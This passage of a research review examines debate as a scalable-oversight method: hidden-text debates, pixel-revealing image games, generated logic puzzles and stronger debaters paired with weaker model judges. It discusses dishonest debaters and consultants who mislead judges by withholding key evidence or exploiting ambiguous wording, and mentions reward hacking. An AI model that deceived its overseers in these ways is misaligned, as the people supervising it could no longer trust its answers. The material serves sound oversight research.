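Debate raised the model judge's accuracy by 28 points, out of a possible gain of about 44. Human judges also gained 28 points, out of at least 29. The size of the human gain is uncertain because the baseline comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, while the debates used 47, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. The 89% maximum for people is also a low estimate, since accuracy reached 98% when the researchers combined the verdicts of six human judges on each debate.

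The 60% baseline makes the earlier null results look less discouraging. The online workers who saw text, extracts and arguments scored about 70%, which would have looked like a ten-point gain if the researchers had compared them with people who saw nothing. But the later judges scored much higher than those workers without reading the story, so the debates had probably improved too.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This result matters most for training because it suggests that rewarding a debater for winning needn't reward deception.

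The benefit depended heavily on the judge. In an online discussion of the results, Valentine, one of the paper's authors, said that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect for GPT-3.5. Neither model had read the stories, so both had plenty to learn, but they were probably poor at weighing arguments. On an exam like MMLU, switching to a weaker judge changes both how much the judge knows and how well it follows a debate. Hiding a text keeps the judge's knowledge fairly constant, which makes differences in how well judges follow a debate easier to see.

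The debaters in these experiments were people or models working from instructions. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the two previous studies and then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of a speech, and the training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

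On 433 hard questions, the judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate. Training consultants in the same way produced no improvement. The researchers also compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over models from different stages of training:

| Procedure | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
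| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The two consultants in the third row never saw each other's speeches, so they couldn't rebut each other. Giving the judge both sides at once therefore accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between one consultant and debate, and rebuttal can account for at most two. Single-turn debates, which leave no chance for rebuttal, did as well as two-turn debates.

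These baselines don't measure headroom because none of them uses an unaided judge. GPT-4-Turbo's 48% in the previous study suggests more than 40 points of headroom. That figure is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning could have changed the headroom and Radhakrishnan's blind judge scored 67% with the stories hidden.

### The retrieval objection

The judges in these experiments are capable of answering the questions but lack the facts. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, and the judge would have scored 92.5% instead of 76% if it had been given the story. Kenton and colleagues also found that their judges did better when they read the text. A supervisor who can read the text and answer well doesn't need a debate. The gain from debate may therefore show only that debaters are good at finding the relevant paragraph. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage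 weakens when judges can see the passage, which supports this explanation.

*L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long documents, reuses 202 questions from QuALITY and reports that retrieved paragraphs are enough to answer most of them. Earlier, Pang and colleagues used the right answer to pick out about 300 relevant words from each text, but their best model still scored only 78%, some 15 points below people. That model was weak at reading by later standards, so *L-Eval*'s finding probably applies better to the models that have since served as judges.

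In the most direct test, Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. In 2022, extracts had likewise helped the online workers, but arguments had not. Together with the small role of rebuttal in the training experiment, these results are fairly strong evidence that quotations account for most of debate's benefit to judges.

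An opponent can still be useful. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of wrong verdicts in human consultancies to a judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and the corresponding figure in the study by Khan and colleagues was 74%. An opponent who has read the same text can supply that passage. Hidden-text debate therefore seems to show that two rival searchers bring out evidence that a single adviser would conceal. This falls short of the original proposal's goal, but it would be valuable to a supervisor with a million pages of records to review.

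Hiding the text also saves human judges time. The sessions run by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, while the stories are about five times as long. The saving hardly matters for a model judge, which can read a story of this length in seconds.

#### The models available in 2023

Researchers hid source texts from judges partly because debates with nothing hidden had failed with the models available at the time. Bowman told an audience in 2023 that full demonstrations with AI debaters on GPQA would have to wait for better language models. Valentine called hidden information a good set-up for the time being.

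That was a good reason in 2023, but it no longer holds because Elasky and colleagues have since tested weaker judges without hiding anything from them. The best justification for a new hidden-text experiment is now the control it gives experimenters.

### Control without a test of reasoning

Hiding a story from the judge lets experimenters control how much the judge knows. They can withhold the whole story, allow 90 seconds with it, or show selected extracts, and measure the judge's performance at each level of access. They can also be fairly sure that the debaters know enough to answer the questions, because a model that reads the story answers more than 90% of them correctly. They can't be that sure with harder exam questions.

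The method should also keep working as models improve, provided the judge wasn't trained on the text. Michael and colleagues warn that GPT-4 has probably seen the Gutenberg stories. This doesn't matter for debaters, who have the text anyway, but it could give a model judge an advantage. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story, which suggests that the questions alone didn't lead it to recall the text. A few quoted lines might, and a test without the story wouldn't detect that. Using new, unpublished stories would avoid the problem, as would using tasks generated by rule.

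Controlling who sees the text can't show how a judge copes with reasoning beyond its own ability. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may know things they can't cite and that a judge can't easily check. Their review of the human judges' mistakes hints at this difficulty. Of the wrong verdicts in debates, 26% involved right answers that quotations couldn't easily demonstrate, and 14% involved answers that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. The review covered only mistakes, so it can't show whether such questions were harder for judges than the rest.

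An experimenter could look for a reasoning gap in QuALITY by letting the judge read each story and keeping only the questions it still gets wrong. A judge that scores 92.5% with the text would miss about 30 of 400 questions, and some of those would have arguable answers or a wrong answer key.

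## Building synthetic tasks with a gap of known size

An experimenter can have a program write new questions that a judge can't answer, instead of searching existing ones for the few that qualify. This takes five steps.

1. The program draws facts or rules at random, such as relations between imaginary animals or the stock of an imaginary warehouse.
2. It computes the right answer from them and produces a wrong one for the other debater to defend.
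3. The experimenter gives the debaters what they need to find the answer, which may be the full list of facts, time to reason, or a tool such as a calculator.
4. The experimenter restricts the judge by showing it less of the material, making it answer at once, or withholding the tool.
5. The experimenter varies one setting that controls difficulty, such as the number of rules somebody has to combine, and tests the judge and the debaters separately at each value. The debates then use a value at which the debaters usually succeed and the judge mostly guesses.

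When a program invents an animal and its colour, nobody can answer a question about that colour from memory. A judge who scores above chance must be reasoning from the material or picking up a clue from the answer options. Leaked questions do little harm, because the program can produce a new set whenever the experimenter wants one. However, a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles will still be better at the next one, even though it can't recall the answer.

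The answer key is correct unless the program has a bug or the rules are ambiguous. A common ambiguity is how to label statements the rules neither prove nor refute, which one reader may call false and another unknown. A program can avoid this by generating questions only about statements it has proved or disproved. It can also generate the thousands of questions an experimenter needs to detect a small gain, and pairs of questions that differ in only one way.

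### Debating over a few pixels

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits were real, but the researchers created the gap by hiding almost all of each picture from the judge. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels from the written stroke until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a small neural network that gave each digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The debaters couldn't misreport pixels, but they could choose ones that would mislead the judge.

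The researchers trained the judge on pixels chosen at random. A search program then played both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge's scores, so neither debater used language or learned to argue.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

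The number of pixels sets the size of the judge's gap, which is 52 points with four pixels and 41 with six. Debate against a committed liar closed a little over 70% of the gap in both cases.

Much of that gain came from making the liar commit to a digit at the start. When the liar can change its claim, it wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the judge is choosing among ten digits, just as it does with random pixels. Under that rule, letting the debaters choose the pixels adds 12 to 15 points. When the liar has to name its digit first, the honest debater only needs to choose pixels that rule out that digit. This adds another 26 points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though a picture counted as a win for honesty only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

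The errors also exposed a flaw in the game's rules. The liar did best by claiming 8 or 9, such as by passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal empty spots. Even when a task's gap is carefully measured, its rules can prevent the honest debater from showing the evidence it needs.

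#### Stronger baselines for the image game

Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a follow-up that adds harder baselines. The follow-up divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four. One player proposes what the picture shows. In consultancy, that player also picks all four cells, while in debate an opponent picks two of them, trying to lower the judge's confidence in the proposal.

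The follow-up also measures the judge's best possible accuracy. On handwritten digits, a classifier that sees the whole picture is right 99.2% of the time, while the judge is right 60.6% of the time with four random cells. With the best four cells for each picture, the judge matches the full classifier, so choosing the right cells can close the entire gap of about 39 points. Experimenters who use exam questions can only estimate this upper limit.

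The table covers three of the six image sets in the follow-up. The judge had trained only on random cells. The last two columns give the share of proposals that were right.

| Pictures | Whole picture | Four random cells | Average over every choice of four cells | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 61% | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| Clothing | 91% | 67% | 79% | 73% | 80% |
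| Colour photographs | 71% | 39% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

Debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points across all six sets. But averaging the judge's scores over all 58,905 possible choices of four cells did almost as well as debate, and slightly better on the photographs. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the proposer from finding unusual combinations of cells that fool the judge. That advantage disappeared when the judge trained on the cells that players choose and could see the proposal. On handwritten digits, about 94% of proposals were then right with both consultancy and the best form of debate.

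These results weaken the 2018 experiment's case for debate, although tiny networks processing pictures are very different from readers weighing arguments. The follow-up also suggests why such games may suit debate badly. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out everything that four cells imply, so an argument about them would add nothing. Arguments should help most when the judge has limited reasoning ability or time, which calls for a different kind of task.

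### Invented categories and chains of reasoning

PrOntoQA generates logic puzzles that are difficult because of the reasoning they require. Saparov and He (2022) built it for *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* to find out whether language models reason or merely recall. The program first creates a hierarchy of three to ten categories and gives some of them properties. It then picks a starting category, puts a named individual in it and climbs the hierarchy one rule at a time for the required number of steps. Finally, it turns the rules into sentences and asks whether the conclusion is true or false.

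In an example from *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Max is a wumpus, every wumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, and impuses are happy, so Max is happy. The example also includes an irrelevant sentence about jompuses and lorpuses. Such sentences make it harder to guess the answer without following the rules.

Saparov and He controlled difficulty mainly by setting the number of steps to one, three or five. They also changed the order of the sentences, because a puzzle is easier when its rules appear in the order the solver needs them. The strongest GPT-3 model of 2022 did well with one and three steps, but no better than chance with five steps and the rules in reverse order.

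They also varied the categories separately from the reasoning. Some puzzles used invented names, some used real animals in true statements, and some used real animals in false statements such as "all mammals are cats". The model did much better on the true puzzles, and going from three steps to five didn't lower its performance on them, because it could skip steps using what it already knew. It did about as well with false statements as with invented names, or slightly worse.

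Invented facts prevent the judge from relying on memory, but a judge that reasons well can still work out from the rules whether a wumpus is happy, without a debate. Its unaided accuracy will stay near 100%, so the experimenter also has to make the reasoning harder. Hiding the rules from the judge would lower its accuracy too, but would create an information gap, as hiding a story does.

On the five-step puzzles with invented names, about 93% of the steps the model wrote were valid. It usually went wrong by taking a valid step that led away from the answer and then failing to return to the right path. A judge like that might be able to check a chain of reasoning it could not have found, which is what debate requires. But checking someone else's step is not quite the same as writing one's own, and Saparov and He didn't test checking.

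#### PrOntoQA as a debate task

Kenton and colleagues included PrOntoQA among the tasks in their large comparison of debate and consultancy. Each answer option was a whole chain of reasoning. The right option was the chain the generator had stored, and they made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not".

That method undermines the puzzle's difficulty setting. Suppose a puzzle's premises are that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The correct chain ends with "Fae is not herbivorous." Applied literally, the replacement rule produces a wrong chain that begins with "Fae is not a cat," which contradicts the puzzle. The dishonest debater then has to deny a sentence that everyone can read, and a judge can reject the chain after one line, however long it is.

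Kenton and colleagues plot judge accuracy on PrOntoQA but don't give the figures, so there is no separate verdict on whether debate helped on this task. The failed debates they read are more informative. Nearly all of them failed because the judge made errors of logic, often despite a correct rebuttal. The judge had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may explain some of those errors, but a lack of useful information in the debates does not.

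### An invented example

The following puzzle is only an illustration. Nobody has run it, and its accuracy figures are assumptions. A program prints 40 sentences in random order, of which these nine matter:

- Sella is a brell. Every brell is a tovin. Every tovin is a cadder. Every cadder is a mosk. Every mosk is blue.
- Every brell is a pelm. Every dell is a pelm. Every dell is a harn. Every harn is green.

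The question is whether Sella is blue or green, and every creature has exactly one colour.

| Participant | Sees | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Question and all 40 sentences | Defend "blue" | May reason at length |
| Dishonest debater | Question and all 40 sentences | Defend "green" | May reason at length |
| Judge | Question and all 40 sentences, then the debate | Choose a colour | Must answer without written reasoning |

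The correct answer is blue, and proving it takes four rules. The dishonest debater also has a four-step argument: brells are pelms, pelms are dells, dells are harns, and harns are green. The second step is false because it reverses the listed rule that every dell is a pelm. The honest debater can point to that rule, and the judge can look it up.

Suppose the judge applies each rule correctly 90% of the time and guesses if it loses the thread. It completes a chain of *n* rules with probability 0.9ⁿ, so

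expected unaided accuracy = (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2.

For the puzzle above, that is 83%. Suppose the debaters get each rule right 99% of the time. The predicted gain in the table comes from the earlier formula for debaters who don't know every answer. As before, the judge is right on 75% of the questions that only the debaters can answer, and the debate leads it to answer wrongly on 5% of the questions it could already answer.

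| Rules in the chain | Judge alone | Debater alone | Predicted gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 0 points |
| 4 | 83% | 98% | +4 points |
| 10 | 67% | 95% | +12 points |
| 20 | 56% | 91% | +17 points |
| 40 | 51% | 83% | +16 points |
| 80 | 50% | 72% | +11 points |

An experimenter who tried only two-rule puzzles would conclude that debate is useless. The gain from debate peaks between 20 and 30 rules, then falls because the debaters also start to lose track of the chain. In practice it would probably peak earlier, because a longer chain also gives the judge more to follow, which would lower the 75%.

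The table is a starting point for choosing the chain length, but the experimenter still has to measure accuracy at each length, because real models' accuracy may not decline so smoothly. The GPT-3 model that Saparov and He tested did well at three steps but no better than guessing at five, whereas a judge with 90% accuracy per rule would still score 80% at five.

If the judge couldn't see any of the 40 sentences, its unaided accuracy would be 50% at every length, but the experiment would be open to the same retrieval objection as one with a hidden story.

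### Giving the debaters a tool

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) created a gap on GSM8K word problems by giving some of the debaters a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, didn't have.

They scored each procedure by how much it rewards honesty. The same model argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when that answer is right, and *p*₂ the probability when it is wrong. The agent score difference is

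log *p*₁ − log *p*₂.

If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gets a score of zero, because the model does as well by lying as by telling the truth. Judge accuracy would not reveal this failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of these problems, so a judge who always believed it would be more than 90% accurate on that sample without checking anything.

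The experiment used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. It simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. For an unaided judge the two probabilities add up to one, so a score of 1.24 means it gave the right answer a probability of 81% on average. The best form of debate raised this to 86%. The gain is modest, but the judge already had most of the answers.

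The calculator probably contributed little to it. The model that wrote the wrong answers had instructions to avoid arithmetic slips, since debaters with calculators would rarely make them, and to look for conceptual mistakes such as subtracting the wrong number. A calculator can't settle which number to subtract, so it gave the debaters an advantage on something the debates were seldom about. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report one average for each procedure, covering debaters with and without calculators, so the averages don't isolate the calculator's effect.

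Giving debaters a tool that the judge lacks creates a useful gap only if the disputed answer depends on it. For example, debaters could run a program that is too long for the judge to trace and argue about its output. The experimenter would also need new problems, because giving debaters a calculator creates no gap if the judge has memorised the answers to GSM8K. Changing the names and numbers in each problem would make memorised answers useless without making the reasoning harder.

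### Wrong answers that give themselves away

A program that generates wrong answers can easily leave a detectable pattern in them. In the PrOntoQA debates, swapping "is" and "is not" often gave the wrong chain more negations than the right one. A judge trained on a few hundred examples could learn to count the negations.

The instructions that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave their answer-writing model list several other clues that can give away a wrong solution. It might ignore some of the numbers in the problem, skip the step containing the error, or add a remark in brackets that the right solution lacks. It might also end in an absurd result, such as a negative height. The model had to draft at least three wrong solutions, check each for such clues and edit the best one. These instructions are sensible, but they don't guarantee that no clues remain. Training a blind judge on the answer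 options alone would test for them.

Synthetic puzzles allow a stricter safeguard because the program can generate them in pairs. In the example about Sella, it can make a second puzzle by reversing two rules. "Every dell is a pelm" becomes "every pelm is a dell", and "every cadder is a mosk" becomes "every mosk is a cadder". Sella is now green. Both puzzles offer the same two answers and the same two chains of reasoning, but a different answer and chain are correct in each. A judge that looks only at the options will choose the same answer twice and score exactly 50%.

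This method also gives the dishonest debater a case to make, because its argument is as long as the honest one and fails at only one link. That makes it harder for the judge to pick the right answer just by noticing which debater is struggling, although a model trained to be honest may still concede once it finds the broken link in its own argument.

### Puzzles that need no opponent

Even a well-made puzzle may not need a debate. An adviser who says that Sella is blue can prove it by listing four rules for the judge to look up, while an adviser who says green can't produce a valid list. A patient judge would therefore do as well with one adviser as with two debaters. An opponent would only help by pointing out the invalid step, which matters in a chain of 40 rules but hardly at all in a chain of four. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* raises a similar objection to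 algorithmic tasks, where a model can supply a formal proof along with its answer.

An opponent helps the judge much more when a claim depends on the absence of something. Suppose that mosks are blue unless they are also ruffs, in which case they are green. An adviser can prove that Sella is a mosk and leave out the rules that also make her a ruff. Every statement the judge hears is true, and without an opponent the judge would have to search all the sentences to discover the omission. An opponent can state the missing rules.

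Irving and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the opponent matters even more. One debater states how many primes lie below some large number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a million, this takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, instead of checking the whole range to count the primes directly.

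Prime counting also cleanly separates new facts from hard reasoning. A well-read judge may know that there are 78,498 primes below a million. Few judges could know how many there are between two seven-digit numbers that a program picked at random, although counting them takes about as much work. Picking the limits at random removes the benefit of memory, and widening the range makes the count harder.

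### What control costs

Better models can quickly make a synthetic task too easy. In 2022, GPT-3 failed on chains of five steps, but current models can follow much longer ones. A judge that can run code could solve the Sella puzzle at any length with a short search program, so adding rules would not help. The experimenter would have to restrict the judge's tools and reasoning time or use a weaker judge. However, the program that generates the task can produce a harder set and its answer key at once, whereas a harder exam needs specialists to write and check it.

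The larger drawback of synthetic tasks is that they are less realistic. Carro and colleagues argue against reducing the gap between debaters and judges to a single factor, such as access to a tool. They chose a debater that ranks above their model judges on public leaderboards, because these rankings reflect a mixture of abilities, and they wrote their statements about real technologies by hand. This makes the debates more natural. But a leaderboard can't show how much more the debater knows about a particular technology, and they acknowledge that their measure is limited.

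A synthetic task can be made more realistic in some ways and still have an exact answer key. Every rule in the Sella puzzle is certain, while many real disputes depend on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find arguments from such evidence hard to judge, and suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point. A program could generate rules that hold 80% of the time, or witnesses who are sometimes wrong, and still compute which answer is more probable.

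Disputes about what a question means are harder to generate, because the program can compute an answer only if the question has a single meaning. Yet a dishonest debater can exploit unclear wording very effectively, as in the TruthfulQA failures that Kenton and colleagues examined. Clear rules prevent this tactic by removing ambiguous questions, so a judge could score well on synthetic puzzles and still fall for it elsewhere.

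## Pairing stronger debaters with weaker judges

Experimenters can also show ordinary problems in full to everyone and rely on the debaters being more capable than the judge. This comes closest to the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind, where a person and an AI system look at the same problem and only the AI system can solve it. It gives experimenters less control than a hidden story or a generated puzzle, because they have to find models and problems that suit each other.

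A capability gap can come from using unequal models, such as a large model to debate and a smaller one from the same family to judge. It can come from restricting the judge, for instance by making a capable model decide without reasoning first. Training can also create a gap, since the debaters may learn to solve problems that neither side had mastered, while the judge stays unchanged.

All of these approaches have drawbacks. A small model may be worse at both solving problems and following arguments, as Gemma 7B seemed to be. A judge that can't reason before answering can still use facts it learned in training, so the restriction does little on questions that test recall. On problems that nobody has mastered, the debaters may have nothing useful to say until training improves them.

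### Five pairings on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used unequal models on 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after an unstated change. The solver has to apply the same change to a new grid and get every square right.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers assigned no sides, so the critic could agree if it thought the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge also assessed the solutions without any speeches. Since the question is whether a given solution is right, those verdicts measure the judge's unaided accuracy.

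Consultancy tends to make judges approve what they see. When most solutions are right, plain accuracy can therefore flatter a judge who checks nothing. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For the wrong solutions, the F1 score is

2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *W*),

where *C* is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejected, *M* is the number of wrong solutions it approved, and *W* is the number of right solutions it rejected. A second F1 score does the same for the right solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because its F1 on wrong solutions is zero.

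The table lists the pairings by the difference between the debater's and the judge's solve rates. A model's solve rate is the share of problems it solves alone. The critic's advantage is how much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Advantages and gains are in points of macro-F1, where one point is 0.01.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater solves | Judge solves | Difference | Critic's advantage | Gain over consultancy |
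|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | about 16 to 20 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | slightly negative | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | about 12 to 17 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | about 16 to 21 | +14.0 |

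Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Including that result, the gains range from 7 to 16 points.

The difference in solve rates doesn't predict which of these results show a gain. A difference of 8.5 points went with a large gain, while differences of 8.7 and 13.2 points went with none. The judge needs to be able to check solutions, which is a different ability from solving problems. Gemini 3 Flash solves only one logic puzzle in eight but has a macro-F1 of 0.72 when it checks solutions it didn't write. On code, gpt-oss-20B reaches 0.79 unaided, about as good as a critic built on a model six times its size.

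The critic's advantage does sort them. The three ranges in the table are estimates based on the finding that, in those pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic. This fits the earlier formula for debaters who don't know every answer.

Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check what the critic says. They reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of these transcripts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Judges in the three successful pairings worked through the solution themselves at least 78% of the time in every format.

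In those pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right solutions they rejected was nearly the same. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

### What five pairings can establish

Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because they have so few pairings. In both unsuccessful pairings the critic had no real advantage and the judge also stopped checking, so the data can't show which of these mattered. Both logic pairings succeeded, but they also used the most capable models, so general ability is another possible explanation for their success.

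The rule is also partly true by arithmetic. A judge that copied every verdict from the critic would get the critic's score, so its gain over its unaided score would equal the critic's advantage. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping. Some of the fall must come from the critic making its mistakes on harder problems, and the judge did not always copy, since its recall would then have been zero when the critic was wrong. Even so, the transcripts in which the judge seems to check everything may overstate how independent it was.

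If the judge scores only as well as the critic, an experimenter could ask the critic for its opinion and leave out the judge. That would have worked here because nobody had trained the critic to win. But debate is supposed to work even when nobody can trust the critic, and a judge who copies an untrustworthy critic offers no protection. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments made a similar point in reply to the post, saying the set-up resembled an elaborate grader more than an adversarial debate. The experimenters agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they also wanted to train models in the zero-sum version.

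### The same debates with a different judge

Elasky and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they kept the larger Qwen pairing's code debates but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, so that proposer, critic and judge were all copies of one model. They also tried each judge with simpler instructions. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Judge | Instructions | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
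|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

The score after debate stays between 0.833 and 0.847. With the original instructions, three-quarters of the gain disappears when a stronger judge replaces the weaker one. The debates are just as good, but the stronger judge does much better without a critic. The last gain in the table isn't statistically significant.

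The judge's instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. Removing this advice raised the smaller judge's score without a critic by about eight points and halved the gain from debate. The experimenters had unintentionally weakened this judge, and they treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain for this pairing. But the same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. An experimenter should therefore try several sets of instructions and use the one with the best unaided score as the baseline, because otherwise part of the apparent capability gap may come from bad instructions.

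### Other measures and a different baseline

The researcher who questioned the format also questioned macro-F1, which favours judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges decide at random. A judge who approves half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% has about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, debate could score higher on macro-F1 even if it doesn't help them judge better.

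In reply, the experimenters calculated what random judges with the same approval rates would score on the larger Qwen pairing's code problems. Debate would lead by about one point with such judges, so the bias explains very little of the 14-point lead. Plain accuracy is easier to interpret, and debate still raised it by 7.6 points in that pairing, 10.8 with Gemini and 10.9 with Opus.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* also adds three pairings on competition mathematics. It counts five of the eight pairings as successes, including two of the new ones, but the comparison with bare solutions changes how to interpret the mathematics results.

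| Debater and judge, on mathematics | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by six points in the gpt-oss pairing, but the judge did just as well when it read only the solution. The proposer's speeches had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected the errors they caused. In the smallest pairing, the judge did five points worse with debate than with the solution alone. Compared with unaided judges, debate helped in four of the eight pairings: the larger Qwen models on code and mathematics, and the two logic pairings.

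Mathematics also has its own problem, because the experimenters score only the final number. Elasky and colleagues left it out of their first paper after pilot debates in which the correctness of the number didn't match the soundness of the reasoning. In one, the proposer reached the right number through a crucial step that nobody had justified, and the critic accepted the step. Scoring against an answer key counts that as a success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also points out that a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final number is wrong, so a judge who finds one may still have to solve the problem, which defeats the purpose of giving the judge an argument to check.

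### An earlier study with mostly negative results

Three months before the five-pairing study, Elasky and Nakasako found little benefit from debate. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on Python tasks and on puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. In some debates, two proposers each had a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges who read speeches.

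The failures were worst when both GPT-5-mini solutions to a Python task were wrong. The judge was right in 11% of these cases after debate and in 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections made the judge assume one of them must be right.

Some conditions also left little to measure because accuracy was already very high or very low. The GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of the Python rounds, while Qwen3-8B was right on only 6% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Debate's only win was on the ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-5-mini, which solved 44% of them, and only when the debaters chose the best of four drafts for each speech.

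Elasky and colleagues later blamed the Python result on faulty tests. An automated review of all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, the source of the Python tasks, flagged problems in 57% of them. One task requires a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Two debaters who read the task correctly would both fail, and a judge who approved their answers would count as fooled.

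Faulty tests may well explain some of the wrong verdicts on code, but they can't explain the weak results on ARC-AGI, where a solution either matches the stored grid or doesn't. The later study also changed the models and dropped the second proposer, so nobody knows which change turned a mostly negative result into a partly positive one.

### Training debaters on problems they have nearly mastered

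All these experiments use models without further training. The original proposal was to train debaters, and a judge who knows too much causes a different kind of ceiling effect during training.

In 2026 another group used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. They tracked how often the proposer's solutions were right during training. For comparison, they trained one proposer on verdicts that the judge gave without a critic, and another on the answer key.

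With Llama 3.1 8B as a weak judge, training with the answer key produced the best proposer, training with the judge but no critic produced the worst, and debate came in between, as the researchers had expected. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the differences largely disappeared. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so its verdicts were nearly as good a training signal as the answer key, with or without a critic. An experimenter who tried only the stronger judge might have concluded that debate adds nothing to training.

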